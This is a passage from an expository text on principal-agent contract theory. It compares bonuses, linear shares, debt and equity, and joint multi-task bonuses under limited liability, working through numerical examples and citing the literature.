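| $2,000 for any order | $1,800 | $16,200 |
| $2,000 for a standard order only | $1,600 | $16,400 |

The last contract is the cheapest, but few companies would offer it, because a salesperson who secured a large order would earn nothing for it. The salesperson would earn more by talking the client down to a standard order. A bonus for any order removes that incentive and costs the company only $200 more on average.

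Low output can also be misleading evidence about the agent's effort. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen take an example from lecture notes in which an outside event, such as the market adopting a rival technology, ruins the project a third of the time whatever the agent does. In the remaining cases, effort raises the chance of the better result from one half to three quarters. Overall, the chances of the low, middle and high outputs are 1/3 each without effort and 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2 with it. The middle output is therefore stronger evidence of idling than the low output, because idling doubles the chance of the middle output but doesn't change the chance of the low one.

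Let the outputs be 0, 30 and 60 and the cost of effort 1. A bonus of 6 for the high output gets the agent to work for an average of 3, and the principal keeps an average of 32, compared with 30 from an unpaid, idle agent. A share would have to be 20% of the output to motivate work. It would leave the principal 28, less than paying nothing, because it also rewards the middle output, which most suggests idling.

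The likelihood-ratio rule can require a very large bonus if the best evidence is rare. *Midterm Review* (2026) shows that a principal who cannot pay more than a fixed cap should pay the cap once output clears a bar and nothing below it, provided higher output is always better evidence of work. Such a contract works like a fixed prize, for example a promotion. Suppose outputs of 0, 2, 4 and 6 have chances of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% without work and 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% with it, and work costs 0.6. Without a cap, the principal pays 2 only for an output of 6, or 0.8 on average. With a cap of 1.5, the principal must pay 1.5 for an output of either 4 or 6, and average pay rises to 1.05. The smallest share of output that motivates work is 30%, which costs 1.2 on average.

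### More than two actions

With several actions, the outcome that best separates the wanted action from one alternative may not separate it from another. The principal then needs to solve a linear program, which means minimizing a weighted sum subject to inequalities that are also weighted sums. For each action a that the principal might want, with probabilities Fₐⱼ and cost cₐ, the program chooses the payments tⱼ so as to

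- minimize the average pay, the sum of Fₐⱼtⱼ over all outcomes,
- while leaving the agent at least as well off with a as with each other action, after costs,
- and keeping every payment at zero or above.

The principal solves one such program for each action and picks the action with the highest average output minus average pay. The program has no solution for an action if the agent could get the same chances of every outcome at a lower average cost by choosing randomly among other actions, because no pay scheme based on outcomes can then induce the original action.

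With n actions, the principal never needs more than n − 1 positive payments. A linear program with m unknown payments has an optimal solution in which at least m constraints hold with equality. Only n − 1 constraints compare actions, so at least m − (n − 1) payments must be zero. With two actions, this leaves one positive payment, consistent with the likelihood-ratio rule.

The resulting contracts can look strange. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen give an example with six outputs and four actions, shown here with the chance of each output and the best payments.

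| Action | 1 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 5 | 5.1 | 5.2 | Cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.01 |
| B | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.50 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 2 | 2.99 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 2.2 | 2.89 |
| Best pay | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 3.93 | 2.04 | 0 | | |

The principal wants action C and pays 2.04 for it on average, which leaves the principal 2.95. Pay peaks at an output of 5 and falls to zero at 5.2, because only action D can produce 5.2 and the principal does not want D. It costs the agent 0.2 more than C and adds only 0.1 to average output. An output of 5.1 never comes from A or B, so it would be ideal evidence for C if D did not produce it even more often. The principal therefore pays a moderate amount for 5.1 and relies more on paying for 5, which C and D produce equally often.

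A share does badly here. The agent would choose C only for a share of 67%, which would leave the principal 1.63. The principal's best share is zero, which gives a profit of 2.01 from action A.

A plain bonus for the top output does almost as well as the best contract. If the principal pays 8.80 for an output of 5.2 and nothing for any other output, the agent's pay just covers the cost of action D, and the principal keeps 2.89. The best contract, which is unusual, earns the principal only about 2% more and gives the agent a reason to hide output.

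Dütting and colleagues also identify conditions under which paying only for the highest output is optimal. One requires that higher outputs are always relatively more likely under costlier actions (the monotone likelihood ratio property) and that costlier actions produce more surplus. Suppose a contract pays something for a lower output, and the principal moves that pay to the top output at a rate that keeps the agent's average pay for the chosen action the same. Cheaper actions become less attractive, because they rarely produce the top output, and costlier actions become more attractive. If the agent switches to a costlier action, the principal gains, because the surplus is larger and the agent is no better off. The example with outputs of 0, 1 and 7 meets both requirements. The six-output example fails the second, because surplus drops from 2.99 to 2.89 between C and D.

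A common shortcut in the theory can hide the advantage of a bonus when the agent can vary effort by small amounts. Many models assume that a slight change from the agent's best effort would not affect the agent's gain, and consider only contracts that meet this condition. *An Implementation Relaxation Approach to Principal-Agent Problems* (2025) constructs a case where a quota bonus beats every share, the best of which is about 73%. The shortcut excludes that bonus because the agent's best effort under it is at a sharp corner, where the condition does not apply. The paper warns that this error matters especially when research on sales pay compares commissions with bonuses.

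### How much a share can lose

To measure the worst case, Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen divide the principal's profit under the best contract by the profit under the best share. With n actions this ratio is at most n. The proof lists the actions that some share can induce, in order of average output. At the smallest share that induces an action, the agent is equally well off with the previous action on the list, so the principal gets the whole increase in surplus from moving to the new action. The principal's profit at that share is therefore at least that increase. The increases add up to the first-best surplus, and there are at most n of them, so some share earns the principal at least 1/n of that surplus.

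Total surplus is never less than the principal's profit, so this argument also gives the limit on lost surplus that Balmaceda and colleagues found, which is the number of effort levels.

In one family of examples, the ratio can get as close to n as one likes. In the example with three actions and parameter ε = 0.1, each action always leads to its own output.

| Output | Cost | Surplus | Smallest share that induces it | Principal's profit from that share |
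|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0% | 1 |
| 10 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 90% | 1 |
| 100 | 97.2 | 2.8 | 99% | 1 |

The agent moves from an output of 10 to an output of 100 only if the agent's share of the extra 90 covers the extra cost of 89.1, so the share must be at least 99%. The principal earns at most 1 from any share contract, but keeps 2.8 by paying 97.2 for an output of 100 and nothing otherwise. As ε shrinks, the outputs grow further apart and the ratio of the bonus profit to the best share profit approaches 3.

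Paying commission only on output above the lowest level helps only partly. A 99% share of output above 1 still gets the agent to produce 100, and the principal keeps 1.99. But it still pays too much at an output of 10, giving the agent 8.91 for an action the principal does not want.

The ratio also has upper limits that do not depend on the number of actions. One depends on H, the highest average output divided by the lowest. If H is less than 2, the best share earns at least half the first-best surplus, and each further doubling of H adds at most 2 to the ratio, so the worst case grows with the logarithm of H. A similar limit holds for C, the highest cost divided by the lowest, with at most 4 added for each doubling.

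Limiting the number of outcomes gives no such protection once there are three or more. Suppose the three actions in the last example have a 1%, 10% and 100% chance of an output of 100, and otherwise produce nothing. Average outputs and costs stay the same, so the principal earns the same from every share as before. Now suppose the most expensive action produces 101 instead of 100 one time in a hundred. The principal can pay 9,720 for an output of 101 and nothing for anything else. The agent receives 97.2 on average, which just covers the cost, and the principal keeps 2.81, compared with 1.01 from the best share. With more actions, the same construction can make the ratio as large as one likes.

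That contract promises 96 times what the output is worth. If the principal could not pay out more than the project brings in, the best contract would also earn about 1.01, and its advantage over a share would almost disappear. The result shows how extreme a contract the model permits, and it probably has little to do with any real employer.

The poor showing of shares in these examples is not special to shares. Dütting and colleagues prove that the best monotone contract, under which pay never falls as output rises, can lose a factor approaching n − 1. Suppose output is 0, 10, 10.1 or 10.2, and the agent has three actions:

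- one costs nothing and has a 10% chance of producing 10
- one costs 8.1 and produces 10, or 10.1 one time in a hundred
- one costs 10 and always produces 10.2

The best contract pays 810 for an output of 10.1 and nothing otherwise, so the agent picks the second action and the principal keeps 1.90. A monotone contract, which never pays less for a higher output, would have to pay at least 810 for 10.2 too, and the agent would collect it every time by choosing the third action. To avoid this, the principal has to pay similar amounts for all three positive outputs, and keeps only about 1. With three actions, the best contract therefore earns the principal nearly twice as much as the best monotone contract.

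### Why these limits can favor shares

Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen call their upper limits "surprisingly positive results". A share loses a large factor only if the agent has many actions, average outputs differ enormously and costs differ enormously, all at the same time. They argue that few of the popular versions of the model have all three features. A share also requires less information. Its profit depends only on the average output and cost of each action, while the best contract depends on the chance of every outcome. (The same paper proves that a share gives the best guarantee when the principal knows only those averages, a result that belongs with the problem of unforeseen options.)

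The argument is convincing about the size of the worst case, but a factor of 2 is still a large loss, and a share can lose a good part of that in ordinary examples with two or three actions. The best contract earns 17% more than the best share in the example with outputs of 0, 1 and 7, and 67% more in the one with outputs of 1 and 3. The loss can also be small. *Three Tiers and Thresholds* (2025) studies an agent who researches private investments and finds that the best contract earns about 1.1 times as much as the best share in its numerical example, and never more than twice as much in its setting. The paper attributes the gap to the share paying for results that reveal little about the agent's work.

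Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti (2021), in *Bayesian Agency*, show that very large ratios arise only when the principal has little to gain. In the table above, for example, the principal earns at most 2.8 from an output of 100. They prove that some share always earns at least 1/ρ of the best profit, minus an amount that shrinks exponentially as ρ grows. For ρ = 50, that amount is less than a ten-millionth of the largest output. But a fiftieth of the best profit is a weak guarantee, so the result is more useful for showing where the extreme cases lie than for choosing a contract.

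A principal who does not know the chances of each outcome may have to learn by trying one contract after another. According to the 2026 survey, the total shortfall against the best share grows as the number of rounds to the power 2/3. For general contracts with m outcomes, the corresponding power is at least 1 − 1/(m + 2), or 0.875 with six outcomes, so the principal learns very slowly. The first shortfall is measured against the best share and the second against the best general contract, so a principal who quickly finds the best share may still earn less than one who slowly approaches a better contract.

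Uncertainty about the agent can favor either kind of pay. Castiglioni and colleagues construct a case where the agent's abilities are unknown and a share does badly, even though each agent can only work or idle. With the numbers rescaled, there are three types of agent, with probabilities 1/21, 4/21 and 16/21. The first can produce 32 at a cost of 16, the second 16 at a cost of 12 and the third 8 at a cost of 7. The best contract pays the agent exactly what the output costs to produce, and the principal earns 2.29 on average. The best share gives the agent 87.5% of the output, and the principal earns 1.33 on average.

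A success-only contract does worse than the share. A bonus of 16 for an output of 32 motivates only the first type and earns 0.76, and no other single bonus earns more. The share's loss grows in proportion to the number of types. But Castiglioni and colleagues also prove that finding a contract that does much better in every such case is computationally intractable, so the principal may not be able to find one.

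In that case, an agent's output reveals their type, so the principal can tailor payments to it. Alon, Dütting and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Analysis of Linear Contracts*, assume instead that agents differ only in their cost per unit of effort. They find that the factor-n loss is a boundary case, arising when the principal knows the agent's cost almost exactly or when only agents within a narrow range of costs are worth motivating. If costs start at zero and higher costs are never more likely than lower ones, some share earns the principal at least a quarter of the first-best surplus, however many actions there are.

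If the agent's cost per unit of effort is unknown and uniformly distributed from zero up to a level at which effort is no longer worth paying for, a share is the best of all contracts. A bonus can be better when the cost is known. In the example with outputs of 0, 1 and 7, hard work takes two units of effort, moderate work takes one, and each unit costs the agent 1. With that cost known, the bonus beat the share by 3.5 to 3.

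Now suppose the cost per unit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 4, and only the agent knows it. Under a 50% share, agents with a cost below 1 work hard, those with a cost between 1 and 2 work moderately, and the rest do nothing. The principal earns 1.25 on average, the most that any contract or menu of contracts can earn. The best bonus for an output of 7 is about 3.69, which earns the principal 1.23 on average.

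## An entrepreneur and an investor: all-or-nothing claims, debt and shares

In the examples so far, the principal wrote the contract and kept everything the agent did not need as pay. An entrepreneur raising money often has more bargaining power, because several investors may compete to fund a good project. The investor is still the principal, who owns the profit and pays part of it to the entrepreneur, but competition leaves the investor with just enough to recover the investment on average. The entrepreneur gets the rest and so wants the contract that yields the most profit after the cost of effort. But paying back the investor weakens the entrepreneur's reason to work.

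Robert Innes studied this problem in *Limited liability and incentive contracting with ex-ante action choices* (1990). The model assumes that:

- the entrepreneur has no money and chooses a hidden effort
- profit can take any value in a range, and higher profits are always relatively more likely with more effort
- both parties are risk-neutral
- liability is limited on both sides, so at a profit of x the entrepreneur receives at least 0 and at most x

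When profit can take a range of values, a contract is a curve that assigns a payment to each value. A share of the profit is only one such curve, so the choice between a share and other kinds of pay can matter.

### A project with a range of profits

Suppose a project needs an investment of 9/32, or about 0.281, and earns a profit x between 0 and 1, in millions of dollars. If the entrepreneur makes an effort e between 0 and 1, the density of profit is 1 + e(2x − 1). Without effort, all profits are equally likely. With an effort of 0.5, profits near 1 are three times as likely as profits near 0. Effort costs the entrepreneur e²/6. This gives:

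- average profit: 1/2 + e/6
- surplus, before repaying the investment: 1/2 + e/6 − e²/6
- chance that profit exceeds z: (1 − z)(1 + ez)

The surplus is highest at e = 0.5, the first-best effort, where average profit is 0.583 and effort costs 0.042. After the investor recovers 0.281, the entrepreneur has a net gain of 0.260.

Each unit of effort adds 1/6 to average profit. If the contract gives the entrepreneur a fraction s of that addition, they choose e = s/2. The first best therefore requires s = 1, in which case the investor's average receipts do not rise with effort.

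### Why all or nothing gives the strongest incentives

The contract has to leave the investor enough to recover the investment, so it should pay the entrepreneur in the outcomes where each dollar increases effort the most.

1. A promise to pay one more dollar at a profit of x costs the investor, on average, an amount proportional to the density there, 1 + e(2x − 1).
2. The promise strengthens the incentive to work in proportion to how fast effort raises that density, which is 2x − 1. Below a profit of 0.5 this is negative, so pay there rewards idling.
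3. The incentive per dollar is the ratio (2x − 1)/(1 + e(2x − 1)), which rises with profit, as in the likelihood-ratio rule. At e = 0.5 it is −0.50 for a profit of 0.3, 0.18 for a profit of 0.6 and 0.57 for a profit of 0.9.
4. The highest profits should therefore carry pay first. Because pay cannot exceed profit, the contract gives the entrepreneur everything at the top, then everything just below it, and so on until the investor's remaining claim only just covers the investment.

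The result is a live-or-die contract. The entrepreneur keeps the whole profit if it reaches a threshold and gets nothing otherwise.

Mann (2025), in *Introduction to corporate finance theory*, derives the threshold from a single expression. Let λ be the value of a dollar that goes back to the investor, μ the value of stronger incentives, f the density of profit and fₑ the rate at which effort changes it. The payment at each profit then affects the total through

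w(x) × [1 + μ(fₑ/f) − λ] × f.

The payment should be x, the highest possible amount, when the bracket is positive, and zero when it is negative. The ratio fₑ/f rises with profit, so the bracket changes sign only once, at the threshold.

In the example, an investor who receives all profits below a threshold z gets an average of

z²/2 + e × z²(4z − 3)/6.

At z = 3/4, the investor's expected payoff is 9/32 regardless of the entrepreneur's effort. More effort makes profits below 0.5 less likely and profits between 0.5 and 0.75 more likely, and the two effects cancel out for the investor. The entrepreneur therefore keeps all the extra profit from effort and chooses the first-best effort of 0.5.

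An investment of 9/32 is the largest that allows the first best. To raise 0.329, the threshold must rise to 0.8, and effort falls to about 0.44. For a much smaller investment, the live-or-die contract would induce too much effort. A threshold of 0.5, for example, raises only about 0.099, and effort is 0.625 because the investor's receipts fall as effort rises. A contract with weaker incentives would reach the first best.

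### A fixed bonus

A live-or-die contract pays the entrepreneur more the further profit rises above the threshold, while a success-only contract pays a fixed bonus for any profit above it. The success-only contract can still reach the first best if the investor is allowed to pay out more than the project earns.

Park (1995), in *Incentive Contracting under Limited Liability*, studied such bonuses for cases where an agent with limited liability cannot simply rent the project. Kim then derived the exact condition under which a contract can reach the first best despite limited liability. Cong and Zhou (2021), in *Optimal Contract under Double Moral Hazard and Limited Liability*, give a comparable condition for projects in which both parties work. When only the agent works, it becomes

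fₑ/f at the highest profit ≥ c′(e*) / (c(e*) + u),

where e* is the first-best effort, c(e*) its cost, c′(e*) the cost of a little more effort, and u what the agent has to gain after that cost.

The condition comes from two requirements: the bonus must average c(e*) + u, and extra effort must raise that average at the rate c′(e*). With a low bar, the bonus is paid almost always, so it costs a lot and gives little incentive. Raising the bar increases the incentive per dollar, up to the value of fₑ/f at the highest profit. If that value is high enough, some bar in between meets both requirements.

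In the example, the required ratio is 0.167/0.302, or 0.55, and the highest available is 0.67. A bonus of 0.919 for any profit of at least 0.762 produces the first-best effort, repays the investor and leaves the entrepreneur a net gain of 0.260.

The condition is much harder to meet when the agent has little to gain. If an investor owned this project and hired a manager whose next best option was worth nothing, the required ratio would be 4. The manager would need a gain of at least 0.208 for any contract to reach the first best. *On the Optimality of One Size Fits all Contracts (2012)* describes the general result for such employers, in which the bonus still starts at a threshold but leaves the agent a rent and produces less than the first-best effort. In this example the investor would not pay for effort at all, because an effort of e costs at least e(1 + e)/3 in pay and adds only e/6 to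 average profit.

An investor who also has limited liability cannot offer the bonus of 0.919, because a profit of 0.8 would not cover it. The bonus can then be no larger than the lowest profit that earns it. The best such bonus is 0.651, paid for any profit of at least 0.651, and it produces an effort of 0.44. The entrepreneur's net gain is 0.2599, compared with 0.2604 under the live-or-die contract.

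Wang and Hu (2021), in *Moral hazard with limited liability*, show that the best contract may have one or two tiers of bonuses, and give new conditions under which bonuses are optimal. A two-tier contract might pay something for a decent profit and more for an excellent one.

### Why the investor's payment may not fall

Under the live-or-die contract, the investor receives 0.74 when profit is 0.74 and nothing when profit is 0.76. Both parties have a reason to tamper with the result.

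An entrepreneur with a profit of 0.74 could secretly borrow 0.02 from a friend and add it to the firm's accounts. The contract would then pay the entrepreneur 0.76, leaving 0.74 after repaying the friend, instead of nothing. An investor who expected a profit of 0.76 would gain by destroying 0.02 of it. Dewatripont, Legros and Matthews (2003), in *Moral Hazard and Capital Structure Dynamics*, suggest that an investor could also make profit look lower by interfering when the firm's results are certified.

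If the entrepreneur could secretly borrow without limit, the live-or-die contract would never pay the investor anything, so the investor would not fund the project. Whatever the profit, the entrepreneur could borrow enough to show 0.75, collect 0.75, repay the loan and keep the whole profit.

Innes therefore also considered contracts in which neither party's payment falls as profit rises. Under these contracts, an extra dollar of profit raises the entrepreneur's pay by between zero and one dollar. The entrepreneur then gains nothing from secret borrowing, because each borrowed dollar adds at most a dollar to the entrepreneur's pay and must be repaid to the friend. This restriction rules out both fixed bonuses and live-or-die contracts, since under either one the investor's payment drops sharply when profit reaches the bar.

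### Why debt is the best monotone contract

Under a debt contract, the investor receives all profit up to a fixed face value D, and the entrepreneur keeps any profit above D. Innes showed that debt is the best monotone contract.

The argument compares debt with any other monotone contract that gives the investor the same average amount at the same effort.

1. When profit is below D, debt gives the investor everything, so no other contract can give the investor more.
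2. When profit is above D, the investor's receipts stay at D under debt. Under the other contract they may keep rising, and once they pass D they never fall below it again.
3. The investor therefore gets more from debt at low profits and more from the other contract at high profits, and the two differences balance out on average.
4. More effort makes high profits more likely, so the investor's receipts rise less with effort under debt. The entrepreneur keeps more of the extra profit and works harder.
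5. The extra effort raises the investor's receipts a little above the investment, so the parties can lower the face value until the investor again just breaks even.

To raise 0.281 by selling shares, the entrepreneur has to give the investor about 52% of the profit. At a profit of 0.2, the investor gets 0.104 from the shares but would get all 0.2 from debt. At a profit of 0.9, the investor gets 0.469 from the shares but would get only 0.316 from debt.

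The face value of 0.316 comes from two equations. For a face value of D, the entrepreneur chooses an effort of 1/2 − 3D²/2 + D³, and the investor receives on average

D − D²/2 + e(D²/2 − D³/3).

Under debt with D = 0.316, effort is 0.38 and the investor receives 0.281 on average. Under equity, an entrepreneur who keeps a share s chooses effort s/2, and the investor receives (1 − s)(1/2 + s/12) on average. This equals 9/32, or about 0.281, when s is 0.479.

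| Contract | The entrepreneur receives | Part of the extra profit from effort that the entrepreneur keeps | Effort | Average profit | Entrepreneur's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live-or-die | All profit if it is at least 0.75 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.583 | 0.260 |
| Fixed bonus | 0.651 if profit is at least 0.651 | 89% | 0.44 | 0.574 | 0.260 |
| Debt | All profit above 0.316 | 76% | 0.38 | 0.564 | 0.258 |
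| Equity | 48% of profit | 48% | 0.24 | 0.540 | 0.249 |

Under equity, the entrepreneur works less than half as hard as in the first best, but the net gain is only about 4% lower. The loss is (0.5 − e)²/6, where e is effort, so small shortfalls in effort reduce the net gain very little.

The difference between debt and equity is small partly because effort adds little in this example. Even without effort, the project would earn 0.5 on average and leave the entrepreneur 0.219, so effort can add at most 0.042 to the net gain. Debt secures 94% of that amount and equity 73%. If the project's success depended mainly on effort, choosing equity would probably cost the entrepreneur much more.

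Shares do worse because they also pay the entrepreneur when profits are low, which is more likely when the entrepreneur idles. Like a success-only contract, debt pays the entrepreneur nothing until profit exceeds a threshold, the amount owed, but above that the entrepreneur's pay grows with profit, so debt is not strictly success-only.

### When tampering is limited

If secret top-ups are small, the entrepreneur and the investor may not need to give up non-monotone contracts. Suppose everyone knows that the entrepreneur can add at most 0.1 to the reported profit, at no cost. The parties can then write a live-or-die contract with a threshold of 0.85. An entrepreneur with a profit of 0.75 or more tops it up if necessary, collects the reported profit and repays the loan. An entrepreneur with less than 0.75 cannot reach 0.85, so the threshold for actual profit is still 0.75 and effort is first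 best.

The same adjustment works for top-ups of up to 0.25. A larger top-up would require a stated threshold above 1, the highest profit the project can earn. The adjustment also fails if the investor can sabotage the project.

*Optimal Security Design under Asymmetric Information and Profit Manipulation* (Koufopoulos, Kozhan and Trigilia, 2019) develops this objection to the monotonicity constraint. In its example, profit is $10, $20 or $30, and the entrepreneur can inflate it by up to $15. An entrepreneur with $20 can therefore report $30, but one with $10 cannot. A bonus for reporting $30 still separates entrepreneurs with at least $20, who all collect it, from those with $10.

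In their model, unlike in Innes's, the entrepreneur privately knows how good the project is and does not choose an effort, though they argue that similar insights apply to hidden effort. They find that the best contract often combines debt with a bonus for the entrepreneur, and that some manipulation takes place under this contract, which investors factor into the price. If top-ups can be large enough, every entrepreneur who can repay the debt also claims the bonus, so the contract amounts to ordinary debt with a face value lower by the amount of the bonus.

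They also find that debt is never the only best contract, because some non-monotone contract always leads to the same payments after manipulation. They concede that non-monotone contracts are hard to find in practice, but point to managers' pay, where large bonuses for reaching a target are common. Requiring a monotone contract hardly matters in the numerical example above, where it costs the entrepreneur less than 1% of the net gain.

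### Debt or a capped bonus

Innes assumed that higher profit is always stronger evidence of effort. Poblete and Spulber (2011), in *The Form of Incentive Contracts*, replace this with a weaker condition that shows more directly where pay should rise. They keep the floor on the entrepreneur's pay and the rule that neither party's payment may fall as profit rises.

Suppose the contract lets the entrepreneur's pay rise a little faster around a profit of x. The entrepreneur then receives slightly more at every profit above x.

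- The cost is proportional to the chance that profit exceeds x.
- The benefit is proportional to how much extra effort raises that chance.

Poblete and Spulber call the benefit divided by the cost the critical ratio. Pay should rise dollar for dollar with profit where the ratio is above a cutoff, and should not rise at all where it is below the cutoff. The best contract therefore depends on how the ratio changes with profit:

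- If the ratio rises with profit, the best contract is debt.
- If the ratio falls with profit, the best contract is a capped bonus, which gives the entrepreneur the whole profit up to a cap and the cap itself beyond that.
- If the ratio is constant, a share is among the best contracts, but so are many others.

In the running example, the chance that profit exceeds x is (1 − x)(1 + ex), and a unit of effort raises it by x(1 − x). The critical ratio is therefore x/(1 + ex), which rises with x. At the effort that debt produces, the ratio is 0.19 at a profit of 0.2 and 0.61 at a profit of 0.8. Making the contract steeper at 0.8 therefore gives more than three times as much incentive per dollar as making it steeper at 0.2.

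The ratio falls when effort mainly prevents bad results, as with the salesperson whose effort won standard orders but had no effect on large ones. Among contracts that never pay less for a bigger order, the cheapest therefore paid the same for large and standard orders.

The ratio is constant when effort affects only whether a project works and luck alone decides how much a working project earns. Let p be the chance that the project works and m the entrepreneur's average pay when it does. The entrepreneur's overall average pay is then pm, which rises by m for each unit added to p. Any two contracts that pay nothing on failure and have the same m therefore cost the same and motivate the same effort, whether they are shares, bonuses or debt. Having several possible levels of output when the project works makes no difference here, because the level gives no further evidence of effort.

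Poblete and Spulber expect a rising ratio to be the most common case. The ratio rises, for example, when profit is effort multiplied by luck and luck is spread evenly over a range that starts at zero. They conclude that shares are rarely the best contract, even though farm tenancies, piece rates and sales commissions all use them. That conclusion seems too strong for real contracts, because the model leaves out risk aversion and uncertainty about the agent's options.

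### When the first-order shortcut is safe

The formulas for effort in this section use the shortcut from graded output, which accounts only for small changes in effort. The shortcut is safe in the running example because average pay under any contract is a straight line in e, so subtracting the cost e²/6 leaves a curve with a single peak. In other settings, an entrepreneur facing a high threshold might prefer to give up completely, which the shortcut would miss.

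Azevedo and Wolff (2025) prove in *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard* that, under certain conditions, the shortcut is valid once the agent's next best option is good enough. One condition is that higher output is better evidence of effort. In their main numerical example, a company owner hires a manager whose output varies around the chosen effort with a standard deviation of $20,000.

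When the manager's next best option is no better than a payment of zero, the best contract pays nothing for output below about $113,000. The manager is then indifferent between aiming for about $177,000 and making almost no effort. The shortcut fails because these two choices are far apart. Once the next best option is worth more than about $600, the contract has to be slightly more generous, so giving up is no longer attractive and the shortcut works.

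Their proof assumes a risk-averse agent, so it does not directly cover Innes's model. The comparison is still useful because an entrepreneur who keeps all the surplus resembles an agent with a good alternative. An investor with all the bargaining power is more likely to offer a contract that tempts the entrepreneur to give up.

### Why firms also sell shares

If debt gives entrepreneurs the strongest incentives of any monotone contract, it is puzzling that firms issue shares. Mann suggests reading Innes's model as a description of very small firms, or of one force among several in larger ones.

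One explanation for shares is that the investor may also work on the project, as a venture capitalist often does. Cong and Zhou study this case. The two people must split each extra dollar of output, so no contract can give both of them the full reward for their effort. If pay could go below zero, an affine contract would be as good as any other. For the case where it can't, Cong and Zhou propose a contract that pays the agent nothing below an output threshold, and above it a fixed bonus plus a share of the additional output.

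The parties can choose how to divide the pay between the bonus and the share. In one of Cong and Zhou's examples, a bonus of 0.59 for an output of at least 0.57 works without any share. A contract without a bonus would have to give the agent 120% of output above 0.35. The principal would then lose 20 cents on each extra dollar and have a reason to hide output.

Limits on how much the entrepreneur can do may also explain why investors hold shares. *Capacity Constraints in Principal-Agent Problems (2024)* finds that the best contract under such a limit gives the investor debt and a fraction of the equity. Once an entrepreneur is working at full capacity, stronger incentives don't increase output.

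Entrepreneurs may also dislike risk. Debt leaves them with nothing after a bad result, and Mann notes that debt becomes a very bad contract as their risk aversion grows. Dewatripont and colleagues show that debt can still be useful if the investor sees the entrepreneur's effort, even though no court could verify it, and the two can renegotiate before they know the profit.

If the entrepreneur has all the bargaining power in renegotiation, the entrepreneur first works under the strong incentives of debt, and the parties then replace the debt with a contract that spreads the risk better. Convertible debt, which the investor may exchange for another claim, achieves the same thing without renegotiation. The investor converts if the entrepreneur has worked and otherwise keeps the debt, and this threat makes the entrepreneur work. Firms that start with debt and later move to shares fit this pattern.

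## Several tasks: paying per success or only if all succeed

An agent who runs two projects can succeed at neither, one or both, so pay need not rise by the same amount with each success, even if each project can only succeed or fail. Under limited liability, a bonus paid only if both projects succeed is often much cheaper than a share of the output, which pays for every success.

### Two tasks and one bonus

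Suppose the agent has two tasks with independent results. Each succeeds with probability 0.8 if the agent works on it and 0.4 otherwise. Work costs the agent 1 per task, and each success is worth v to the principal. As on a single project, the smallest bonus per success that motivates work is 2.5. Across both tasks, the principal then pays 4 on average for work that costs 2, so the agent's rent is 2.

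If the principal instead pays a joint bonus B, the agent compares:

- work on both tasks: 0.64B − 2
- work on one task: 0.32B − 1
- work on neither: 0.16B

The agent prefers working on both tasks to working on one if B is at least 3.125, and to working on neither if B is at least 4.17. The principal therefore offers 4.17, which makes the expected payment 2.67, and the agent's rent falls to 0.67.

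| Successes | Chance if the agent works on both | Chance if the agent idles | Pay per success | Joint bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 36% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 32% | 48% | 2.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 64% | 16% | 5.00 | 4.17 |

Exactly one success is more likely when the agent idles than when they work on both tasks, so paying for it rewards idling. For each dollar the principal pays for one success, they must raise the pay for two successes by 33 cents to keep the agent working. Two successes are four times as likely with work as without, so under the likelihood-ratio rule the principal pays only for two successes.

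*Limited-Liability and Incentive Contracting with Multiple Projects* (Laux, 2001) studies a risk-neutral manager with limited liability who runs several projects. As Bougheas and Wang (2021) summarize its main result in *A Theory of Outside Equity*, the best contract pays the manager only if every project succeeds, unless the projects' returns are perfectly correlated.

### Any number of tasks

With N tasks, an agent who works on k of them earns the joint bonus with probability p₀ᴺrᵏ, where r = p₁/p₀ is the likelihood ratio of a single success. Each further task the agent works on multiplies this probability by r, so it adds more than the task before but costs the same. If working on one task is worthwhile, working on the rest is even more so. The agent therefore either works on everything or idles on everything, and the contract only has to make full work at least as good as complete idling:

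- smallest joint bonus: B = Nc / (p₁ᴺ − p₀ᴺ)
- rent: p₀ᴺB = Nc / (rᴺ − 1)

Paying only if all N tasks succeed leaves the agent a rent of Nc/(rᴺ − 1), which is the single-project formula with Nc as the cost of effort and rᴺ as the likelihood ratio. Paying per success leaves a rent of Nc/(r − 1), which grows in proportion to the number of tasks.

| Tasks | Rent with pay per success | Joint bonus | Rent with joint bonus | Value of a success above which the principal pays for work |
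|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 4.17 | 0.67 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 3 | 6.70 | 0.43 | 2.86 |
| 5 | 5 | 15.75 | 0.16 | 2.58 |
| 10 | 10 | 93.22 | 0.01 | 2.50 |

The last column applies to the joint bonus. Work is efficient when a success is worth more than 2.5, so with ten tasks the principal pays for almost all efficient work.

The rent falls because the reward for one task acts as a deposit on the others. The agent has no money to put down, but an agent who expects to succeed at the first task risks losing that reward by neglecting the second. Bougheas and Wang call this cross-pledging.

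An affine contract that charges the agent 4.17 up front and pays 4.17 per success matches the joint bonus unless both tasks fail, in which case the agent would owe 4.17. If the agent works, both tasks fail only 4% of the time, so limited liability saves the agent very little on average.

If a success is worth 6, the joint bonus is the same as a debt contract with face value 7.83. The principal takes the whole 6 after one success and 7.83 of the 12 after two. If a success is worth less than 4.17, the principal receives less from two successes than from one. The contract is then live-or-die, and the principal has a reason to sabotage the second task.

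### More work than is efficient

According to Laux, combining projects under one manager relaxes the limited-liability constraint, which can lead the principal to overload the manager. Suppose a manager already works on one valuable task for a success bonus of 2.5, which averages 2. A success at a second task is worth only 2. Working on it adds 0.8 to average output but costs the manager 1, so it is inefficient.

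But with a joint bonus for both tasks, average pay rises only from 2 to 2.67. The principal assigns the extra task because it brings in 0.8 for 0.67 more in pay, a gain of 0.13. The manager's rent falls by more than that, from 1 to 0.67, but the manager still signs because a rent of 0.67 is better than nothing.

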